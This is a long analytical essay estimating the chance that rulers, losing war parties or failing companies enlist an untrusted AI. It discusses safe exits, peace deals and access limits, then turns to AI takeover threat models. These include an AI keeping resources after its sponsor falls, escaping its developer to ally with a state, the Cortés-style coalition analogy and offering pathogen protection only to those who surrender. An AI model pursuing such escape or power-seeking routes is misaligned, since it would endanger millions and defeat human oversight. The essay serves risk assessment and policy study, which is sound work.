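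The estimate excludes plotters who have a loyal AI, which is Forethought's central case, but includes the rulers they threaten. AI could increase the number of such rulers, because plotters currently need the cooperation of soldiers. If AI systems replaced the soldiers, a handful of people or even one person might be able to seize power, including in an established democracy. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to try.

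Most recent coups have happened in poor countries with few chips. But if the head of an AI laboratory wanted to depose a president, that president would probably live in a rich country and have access to several of the strongest models. He might give one of them emergency powers because he suspected that another was already working against him. Forethought warns that militaries facing an existential threat may regard poorly vetted AI as "a lesser evil".

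AI could also make rulers safer. A dictator whose police and army consist largely of machines that obey him has little to fear from his officers, and Forethought thinks he might stay in power indefinitely. The number of threatened rulers could therefore rise for some years and then fall far below today's level. Both effects depend on AI much stronger than what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and there is no data to estimate the size of either. If coups doubled, the low count of about 20 threatened rulers per decade would become 40, still far below the high count of 140.

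### The share with access

AI developers already have powerful AIs of their own. For other companies, governments and armed groups, a reasonable estimate of the chance that they could obtain one is 1% to 5% now and 10% to 60% in ten years.

| Step | Now, low | Now, high | In ten years, low | In ten years, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could obtain and run a leading AI in time | 50% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
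| Of those, could change the outcome with it | 2% | 6% | 25% | 65% |
| Of those, could get no AI they had good grounds to trust | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **Share with access** | **1%** | **5%** | **10%** | **60%** |

The first row rises because running a given level of AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. If that continues, a rebel commander in 2036 could run something like the best AI of 2035 on a gaming computer. This trend may not continue, because the best open-weight models have become far larger and governments could restrict their release.

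The second row is a judgement. The present figures are low because today's AI can mainly help actors who need money or information, such as a ransomware gang or a ruler trying to uncover a plot. The figures for ten years from now allow for much stronger AI, but also for enemies who have it. They could be far too high if wars still depend mostly on soldiers and ammunition, and that mistake would affect the figures for nearly every threatened actor.

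The 50% in the third row allows for the possibility that researchers learn to verify an AI's loyalty and that half of these actors can get a verified system. A regime under sanctions might be unable to buy one, and would then have to choose between downloading an unverified AI and going without.

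## What total do these numbers give, and what would lower it?

The counts of rulers, armies and companies add up to 31 threatened actors per decade at the low end and 330 at the high end. Both sums are too high, because some actors appear in more than one count and others would have no time to enlist an AI. A reasonable middle count has 47 rulers (the number on the Cline Center's list for the 2010s), 30 sides in wars (15 that lose outright and 15 that narrowly escape) and 20 companies, of which about nine are AI developers. The figure of 20 companies is five times the strict count and a fifth of the loose one.

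### Duplicates and surprises

These sums exclude fallen regimes because adding them to a list of ousted leaders would count nearly half of those leaders twice. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also changed the regime.

A government that is losing a war may also face a coup, and so be counted twice. In Fearon and Laitin's data, the government lost in 17 of the 71 decisive results that could have ruined somebody, about a quarter. Applying that share to civil wars, and adding the governments that lose to other states, gives 3 possible duplicates in the low count, 7 in the middle one and 28 in the high one. Removing all of them would remove too many, since many governments lose wars without facing a coup, but even that lowers each total by less than a tenth.

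Some rulers face several coups, so counting attempts counts those rulers more than once. The 22 or so attempts of the last ten years threatened about 20 rulers. Removing repeats in the same proportion would lower the middle count by 4 and the high count by 13. Cartels that fight governments may also appear in both the company and war counts. My guess is that this adds one duplicate to the middle count and five to the high one.

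Then there are the rulers who never saw the coup coming. Plots that came to light before anyone acted make up 281 of the 1,161 entries on the Cline Center's list, and in those cases somebody evidently had warning. If a third of the open attempts took the ruler completely by surprise, about a quarter of all the entries should go. The low count needs no such cut, because it already balances surprised rulers against those who feared a coup that never came. Losing armies and failing companies usually have months. (The access figures already allow for actors who have some warning but too little to set up a model, so a bigger cut here would penalise them twice.)

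| Threatened actors per decade | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers facing overthrow | 20 | 47 | 140 |
| Sides facing defeat in war | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Companies and criminal enterprises | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Duplicates | −3 | −12 | −46 |
| No warning | 0 | −11 | −32 |
| **Actors left** | **28** | **74** | **252** |

AI developers are unusual actors, because they already have a powerful AI but their managers lose much less from failure than a deposed dictator does. Treating each developer as one ordinary actor assumes that these differences roughly cancel. In the middle case below, this assumption implies a failing developer is about a seventh as willing to gamble as a ruler with access to a similar AI.

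### Low, middle and high

Access changes during the decade, so the calculation uses an average. A steady rise from 1% to 10% averages 5.5%, the middle case of 2% to 25% averages 13.5%, and a rise from 5% to 60% averages 32.5%. The three-decade figures assume that access then stays at the level it reaches after ten years and that the number of threatened actors is the same in every decade.

| | Low | Middle | High |
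|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened actors per decade | 28 | 74 | 252 |
| Average share with access, first decade | 5.5% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
| Share of those who would gamble | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Expected number, first decade | 0.015 | 0.5 | 16 |
| **At least one in a decade** | **1.5%** | **39%** | **nearly 100%** |
| **At least one in three decades** | **7%** | **90%** | **nearly 100%** |

In the middle case, each threatened actor has a chance of about 1 in 150 of enlisting an untrusted AI during the first decade.

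The expected number in the high case is about a thousand times that in the low case. Most of that gap comes from access and willingness, which together differ by a factor of about 120, while the number of actors differs by a factor of nine. Even that factor of nine overstates the uncertainty in the counts, because the high count assumes that coups return to their Cold War frequency and includes guesses about hidden defeats and executives who fear prison.

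The total also depends more on what we assume about AI developers than their small number suggests. If the nine developers in the middle case were as willing to gamble as rulers, the expected number of bargains in the decade would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9, and the chance of at least one would rise from 39% to 59%.

### Averaging instead of picking the middle

The middle case gives 90% over three decades, which is too high because it leaves out the doubts that apply to all these actors at once. Averaging the probability over many combinations of assumptions corrects for this.

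Three values for each of three factors give 27 combinations. For the number of actors and for access, suppose the middle value has a 50% chance of being right and the low and high values have 25% each. For willingness, the record of chemical and nuclear weapons suggests the lower half of the range is more likely, so suppose 1% and 5% each have a 40% chance of being right and 20% has a 20% chance. The combination of all three high values then has a weight of only 1.25%, and the combination of all three low values has 2.5%. The weighted average of the 27 probabilities is 40% for one decade and 70% for three.

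All of those combinations assume that some threatened actors would get a suitable AI and use it. Perhaps none will, either because the AI they can obtain is never strong enough to reverse a defeat or because cornered leaders everywhere find the idea insane. If there is a 20% chance that something like this holds for practically everybody, the results fall to 32% and 56%. The 20% is a guess, but leaving it out would amount to assuming the chance is zero.

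| Method | One decade | Three decades |
|---|---|---|
| Use the middle case alone | 39% | 90% |
| Average the expected numbers, then apply the formula | 59% | 98% |
| **Average the probabilities** | **32%** | **56%** |

The second method's answers are too high because a few combinations with a dozen or more expected bargains raise the average, even though the probability of a bargain can't exceed 100% in any of them.

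So the best estimate is roughly one in three over the next decade, and a bit over one in two over the next three decades. Doubling the 20% chance that nobody is able and willing would lower these to 24% and 42%, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain the estimates are.

### What a sceptic and a worried reader would have to believe

A sceptic who puts the chance for the next decade at 5% and a worried reader who puts it at 90% could each reach their figure by changing one number in the middle case.

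| Change only this | Middle case | To reach 5% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened actors in the decade | 74 | 8 | 340 |
| Average share with access | 13.5% | 1.4% | 62% |
| Share who would gamble | 5% | 0.5% | 23% |

Neither of them can reach their conclusion by disputing the number of actors, because eight is fewer than the number of rulers who faced open coup attempts in the last ten years, and 340 is more than the high count even before removing duplicates.

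The sceptic's best argument is about willingness, because too few governments have faced ruin with weapons of last resort to show that 0.5% is wrong. Arguing from access is harder, because access would have to average 1.4% over the decade. That is near the bottom of the range for today, so AI would have to stop getting more useful to losing sides almost immediately. A sceptic could also accept every other number above and still arrive at 4% by being 90% sure that the whole idea fails for some reason common to all these actors.

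A worried reader also has the strongest case on willingness. The 23% is only just outside the range, and it becomes plausible if governments hand over control in small steps without noticing they have made a decision. Access could average 62% over the decade only if the most pessimistic figure for ten years from now were already true.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how leaders behave when they could use an AI that might save them, so better data on coups would barely affect it.

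### How much any measure can achieve

When the expected number of bargains is small, halving any one factor roughly halves the chance of at least one. The effect weakens as the expected number grows. Halving it from 0.5 lowers the chance from 39% to 22%, but halving it from 3 only lowers the chance from 95% to 78%. In the high case, where the expected number is 16, halving it makes no visible difference, and lowering the chance to 50% would take a cut of about 96%. Averaged over all the combinations, halving one factor lowers the chance of at least one bargain in the next decade from 32% to 22%.

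### Safe exits for rulers

A ruler who can retire in comfort has less reason to gamble, and many rulers used to have that option. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, counted 52 countries that had taken in at least one dictator since 1946. The United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France took in the most.

Exile has become harder for the rulers most likely to need it. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who had not. The two groups used to go into exile at nearly the same rate, but now those with atrocities on their record are about six times less likely to flee. Krcmaric dates the change to 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet and governments agreed to set up the International Criminal Court. Leaders who have presided over atrocities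 also tend to fight longer civil wars. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Muammar Gaddafi, who fought until rebels killed him.

Kubota and colleagues doubt this. Among 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014, they saw no sign that those who left after the late 1990s had better human rights records than those who left before. If brutal rulers had stopped fleeing, the later exiles should have better records. However, the study uses a five-point score averaged over each leader's time in office, which may hide the difference between a harsh police state and a mass killing. Few leaders flee in any given year, so both findings depend on a small number of cases. Bashar al-Assad, one of Krcmaric's examples of a ruler who would cling to power until the end, fled to Moscow in December 2024.

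Exile is often tolerable for those who get away. In Kubota and colleagues' data, 58% eventually went home, about a third faced prosecution there, and assassins killed only two of those who died abroad. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), a later paper on this research, describes most exiles as returning home and resuming power, but the 2022 figures imply that fewer than half held office again.

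But a promise of safety may not last. Liberia's president Charles Taylor stepped down in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Less than three years later, Nigeria handed him over under American pressure, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A ruler also can't always count on former allies to protect him. American forces seized Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his own vice-president took over the government. In October that government confirmed that it had neither sought his release nor requested immunity for him (Primera, 2026, *Venezuela confirms it did not seek Nicolás Maduro’s release or request immunity*). American prosecutors argue that since neither the American nor the Venezuelan government recognised Maduro as president, the court shouldn't either.

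Better guarantees are possible. Gambia's Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. West African governments threatened to remove him by force, but they also joined the African Union and the United Nations in pledging to respect his security and rights and not to punish any country that hosted him. In January 2017 he flew to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that does not belong to the International Criminal Court. The threat probably mattered as much as the promises, since weeks of diplomacy had already failed to make him leave.

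Some dictators can arrange to be safe at home. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014), using data from 1875 to 2004, found that dictators who left their own constitution in place when their country became democratic were less likely to be severely punished. Such a constitution protects them partly by preserving the influence of the army and local elites, which is a lot to ask of a new democracy. It also requires a negotiated handover, and a ruler with rebels outside the capital may find nobody willing to negotiate. Geddes and colleagues report preliminary evidence that dictators are more likely to be punished when another dictatorship replaces theirs, so a constitution may help least when the ruler is in most danger.

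One of two serious objections to making exile easier is that exiles cause trouble. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) compared countries whose leaders escaped abroad with countries whose leaders were killed, and found a link between exiled leaders and instability back home. That instability could add new threatened rulers to the count. If safe exits made threatened actors 20% less willing to gamble on an AI they don't trust but increased the number of such actors by 25%, the two effects would cancel out.

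The other objection, which is moral as well as practical, is that offering safe exile to rulers who have committed atrocities could weaken a deterrent. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution should deter atrocities for the same reason that it prolongs wars, because a ruler knows that committing them would lose him the option of safe exile. Limiting the offer to rulers who have not committed atrocities would preserve that deterrent, but most of them can already leave, so the offer would make a difference mainly to those who have.

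If good exit offers stopped half of the rulers who would otherwise enlist an AI, which is an optimistic assumption, the chance for the decade would fall from 39% to 32%, since rulers make up 32 of the 74 actors in the middle case. Extending the offers to the losing sides in wars, with the same success rate, would lower it to 27%. That extension is not far-fetched, because Kim (2024) describes exile as common among rebel leaders, though seldom studied.

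### Peace settlements and help for losing sides

A peace settlement removes the threat of ruin, at least for a while. If settlements did this for half of the 23 sides losing wars in the middle case, the chance for the decade would fall to 34%.

The main objection is that fights for control of a central government, which are the most likely to produce desperate leaders, seldom end in power-sharing. Outsiders can make a settlement more believable by stationing troops between the two sides, but only if the troops stay.

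Foreign governments could instead offer a losing side enough support to survive. A president who can count on an ally's army has little reason to enlist an AI he doesn't trust.

But rescuing one side of a war can put the other side in danger. If a government that was about to fall recovers and starts to crush the rebels, the rebels face ruin instead, and the number of threatened actors hasn't changed. Help therefore works best against a mutiny, as in Tanganyika in 1964, or a foreign invasion, where the attackers can give up without being destroyed. In a civil war, help probably needs to come with a settlement.

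Support could even include an AI that experts had verified as loyal, if researchers learn how to verify this. A regime that relied on such an AI would no longer count toward the estimate. But many people would reasonably object to giving a failing dictatorship a dependable AI, because it might keep the dictator in power for life.

### Limits on access

Restricting access to strong AI could have the largest effect because it affects rulers, rebels and companies at once. If export controls, better security and delays to open-weight releases held access at its present level for five years, and access then rose at the same speed as before, average access over the decade would fall from 13.5% to about 5%. The chance of at least one bargain would fall from 39% to about 17%.

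Over three decades, the same delay lowers the chance only from 90% to 85%, because nearly everyone who would have had access still gets it eventually. A delay helps much more if researchers use the time to learn how to verify an AI's loyalty, or if governments use it to make exits and settlements more reliable.

The limits may not hold, since a five-year freeze would need both American and Chinese developers to cooperate. Limits would also concentrate strong AI in fewer hands, which helps an insider who might use a loyal AI to seize power. Badly designed limits could backfire by keeping verified systems from sanctioned regimes while failing to stop copies of unverified ones from reaching them.

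These measures work better together. In the middle case, combining a five-year delay with exits that stopped half of the rulers and losing sides from gambling would lower the chance for the decade from 39% to 11%. In the high case, the chance would still be 98% with both measures in place.

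## Would one such bargain be enough to cause a catastrophe?

The chance of at least one bargain is the right figure to use only if a single bargain can do enormous harm. If each one ruined only the country that tried it, the expected number of bargains would be a better guide, because two would do about twice as much damage as one. Here, a catastrophe means a disaster that spreads far beyond the sponsor's territory, such as a war or epidemic that kills many millions of people, or an AI that takes lasting control of several countries.

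In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos could assume that the first trigger ends civilisation because he counts only those who have the "full stack", meaning both the weapon and the means to deliver enough of it. For nuclear weapons, he counts about two such people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are fairly well known. Very few of the 74 threatened actors in the middle count would have the full stack.

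If each bargain has some chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is that chance multiplied by the expected number of bargains. The at-least-one formula then works as before, with these results for the next decade:

| Chance that a bargain causes a catastrophe | At least one catastrophe, middle case | Averaged over all the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 32% |
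| 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Averaging lowers the answer in the first row but raises it in the other two. When most bargains do limited harm, a dozen of them are much more dangerous than one, so the more alarming combinations of assumptions have more effect on the average.

### What has to happen after the bargain

An untrusted AI that turns out to be loyal could help a brutal ruler stay in power. That would be terrible for his subjects, but the harm would usually not spread far. A wider disaster would probably require an AI with ambitions of its own.

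The AI then needs resources that it can keep. Sixteen chips and a militia's bank account would not be enough to do much, and it can't rely on its sponsor, who was expecting to lose. An open-weight model would survive the sponsor's defeat because copies of it already exist all over the world, but it would lose the chips, money and authority the sponsor gave it unless it had moved them somewhere safe. Finally, it has to overcome states with bigger armies and their own AI systems, or do them immense damage without winning.

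The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that AIs might build up such power by pooling money through cryptocurrencies, paying for their own protection, and growing until they could resist small states. He is particularly concerned about civil war in a weak state, because AIs that won it could gain a state of their own.

But his theory of war also suggests that other countries might not wait. Two sides can avoid war if each trusts the other to keep a bargain, but a side that is rapidly getting stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's terms next year. So its opponents have a reason to attack while they are still ahead. An AI that had just taken over a bankrupt country might have to fight long before it was ready.

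### Cortés and his allies

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the usual example of a few outsiders who took over an empire with local help. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an AI Impacts essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Shulman told Patel that an AI might similarly win local battles with better technology and become the centre of a coalition, while human factions did most of the work of subjugating humanity for their own reasons. He noted that Cortés's allies all gradually became subjects too.

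Historians support the first half of this story. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), Matthew Restall estimates that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besiegers. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, tens of thousands of local besiegers went home. They returned only when the city was close to falling.

Spain's most important ally, the city-state of Tlaxcala, had been holding out against the Aztecs for decades, so it was roughly a threatened actor. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) why such allies misjudged the bargain. A Mexican city-state that won a war usually taxed the losers but did not try to run their politics or religion, and the allies had no reason to know that Spain's empire worked differently.

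The second half of the story was slower and less uniform than Shulman's summary suggests. The Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico when Tenochtitlán fell, and they fought there for another 26 years. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes how its people kept reminding the crown of their services for centuries.

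Huejotzingo, another ally, did worse. In 1560 its leaders begged for relief from a tribute of 14,800 pesos, about seven times what they had paid before. The Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* also says that Cortés had always treated the city well and taken only a little gold. The heaviest demands came 39 years after the victory, when most of the people who had agreed to the alliance were presumably dead. A ruler who watched how an AI behaved for a year or two would likewise learn little about how it would behave decades later.

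Disease complicates the comparison. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) shows that it killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlán, after a reign of only eighty days. It also killed chiefs allied with Cortés, who reported that local leaders wanted him to choose the replacements. The epidemic therefore gave him more power over his own side as well.

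PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* argues that Cortés could not have won without smallpox, and estimates that it cut the capital's population by 40% in a year. McCaa doubts that anyone can calculate an exact toll, but thinks it was far higher than in European epidemics and less than half. He also cites a military history that describes the victory as "more political than military".

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, objected to Kokotajlo's essay that if disease destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, their fall is little evidence that a small force can win through slightly better technology and cunning. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had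 about a thousand European soldiers and no epidemic to help him, but ports are much easier to take than an empire.

I think the caveat should stay, because the chaos in Mexico mostly hurt the Aztecs, who lost their ruler and many commanders while their subjects were changing sides. If an AI joined a collapsing regime, the chaos would hurt its own side, and its opponents would be winning.

A weak sponsor could be enough to cause a catastrophe if AI becomes able to design biological weapons. Shulman thinks these weapons need less equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction, so an AI that could design them might deter a superpower from destroying its data centres even if its sponsor was poor. The AI could also offer protection from a disease only to those who surrendered.

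Shulman also points out that an AI needs fewer allies if it makes each one stronger. In the wars against Iraq, American forces inflicted about 100 losses for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were more accurate, and AI could make weapons much more accurate still. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but had to fight insurgents under legal and ethical limits. An AI without those limits could watch everybody through their phones.

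This argument is more convincing for a strong ally than for a desperate one. The United States already had thousands of aircraft, tanks and missiles that better aiming could improve. A regime with forty drones and little fuel would gain much less from it.

### Why one might not be enough

Small conquistador forces often failed despite having better weapons, though most people have never heard of the ones that did. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guesses that between six and twelve parties wandered the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro are the two successes, between one in seven and one in four expeditions succeeded. Kokotajlo notes that the other expeditions may have failed because there were no more empires of that size to conquer.

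A typical threatened actor is also a bad base for an AI. It is usually poor, and whoever is trying to destroy it is already watching it. An army that has surrounded a capital can cut the power to a data centre without knowing what runs inside. A ransomware gang is harder to find, but it has no territory and can't protect a building full of servers from the police.

The desperate party's opponents would have AI too. In another online discussion, Barnett argued that future wars are unlikely to set humans against AIs, because AIs will disagree among themselves as people do, and both sides will include humans and AIs. He therefore thought misalignment should not be treated as the main concern in such a war. In his view, wars mostly happen when the institutions that keep the peace break down.

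Another participant gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI and allies with North Korea, and said this could not happen if OpenAI had solved its alignment problems. Barnett answered that such an AI might simply be aligned with somebody we dislike. The participant replied that OpenAI presumably didn't want its AI to escape, so it must have failed at some technical task. The participant granted that ending all human conflicts would also solve the problem, because the AI would have no group to join, but thought this might be much harder.

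The reply seems right about the example. An AI that ends up in Pyongyang against its developer's wishes is a failure of alignment, whatever it does next. But if the AIs on the other side are reasonably loyal, as Barnett pictures them, an escaped AI and its sponsor would face a coalition with far more chips and would probably lose. The other participant expected those AIs to be misaligned as well, and perhaps not to care much which side won. A rich country's advantage in AI would then be worth much less.

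A failed attempt might frighten governments into taking precautions, though the history of nuclear security suggests the effect would fade. Bunn's *Beyond Crises* describes long stretches of complacency in the United States, interrupted by shocks. In 1960 a congressional team visited a base in Europe and found foreign pilots in aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, guarded by one 18-year-old with a carbine. The US government then began fitting locks to the weapons it kept there. The 1972 attack on the Munich Olympics led to stricter rules for nuclear material. A 1985 review prompted about $1.5 billion of security improvements, but within a few years the budgets were shrinking again.

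A warning about AI would also do more to restrain secure governments than desperate ones, whose other options would be as bad as before.

### The few actors that matter most

A nuclear-armed government or a leading AI developer could give an AI far more than a typical threatened actor. The government has weapons that make other countries hesitate to attack. The developer has some of the world's largest data centres and probably a stronger model than any on the market.

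Actors able to cause a catastrophe rarely face ruin. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of four political crises in nuclear-armed countries: the French generals' coup in Algeria in 1961, China's Cultural Revolution, the Soviet collapse, and Pakistan's instability since the 1980s. Some came close to disaster. During the coup in Algeria, officers with competing loyalties had a nuclear device within reach at a test site. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China's new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas.

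Israel's 1973 war, South Africa's transition and Wagner's march on Moscow in 2023 bring the total to seven crises in about 80 years, or roughly one per decade. Some are weak examples. Mao started the Cultural Revolution himself, and Pakistan's army, which controls the country's weapons, has more often overthrown governments than feared for its own survival. But nine countries have nuclear weapons now, compared with four in 1961, so one crisis per decade still seems reasonable.

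At the earlier rate of about one in 30 per year, the five AI developers with the most computing power would have between one and two departures per decade. Rounding up to two, to allow for near misses like OpenAI's crisis in 2023, gives three powerful actors in the middle count of 74.

The table separates these three from the rest. It assumes that powerful actors are about three times as likely as the others to have access to a strong enough AI, but no more willing to gamble.

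| Middle case, next decade | Typical actors | Powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened actors | 71 | 3 |
| Average share with access | 13.5% | 40% |
| Share who would gamble | 5% | 5% |
| **Expected number of bargains** | **0.48** | **0.06** |
| AI is disloyal and ambitious | 50% | 50% |
| Gains resources it can keep | 20% | 80% |
| Outlasts any defeat of its sponsor | 50% | 75% |
| Overcomes its opponents or does them immense damage | 20% | 50% |
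| **Chance that a bargain causes a catastrophe** | **1%** | **15%** |
| **At least one catastrophe** | **0.5%** | **0.9%** |

The chance that at least one powerful actor makes such a bargain is about 6%, compared with 39% for at least one of all 74 actors. The chance of a catastrophe from either group is about 1.4%. Averaging over the earlier uncertainty about numbers, access and willingness would raise this to nearly 2%.

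The figures for the four steps after the bargain are guesses, and other people could reasonably choose ones several times higher or lower. With these guesses, the three powerful actors among the 74 account for about two-thirds of the danger. That share depends on how much more likely a powerful actor's bargain is to end in catastrophe than a typical actor's. Typical actors would make about eight times as many bargains, so they would be the larger danger if that ratio were below about eight.

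Biological weapons could raise the chance that a bargain ends in catastrophe more than anything else. If an AI could design a devastating pathogen with a failing militia's money and a rented laboratory, that chance might be 10% for a typical bargain instead of 1%. The total risk would then rise to between 5% and 6%, and most of it would come from actors little known outside their own regions.
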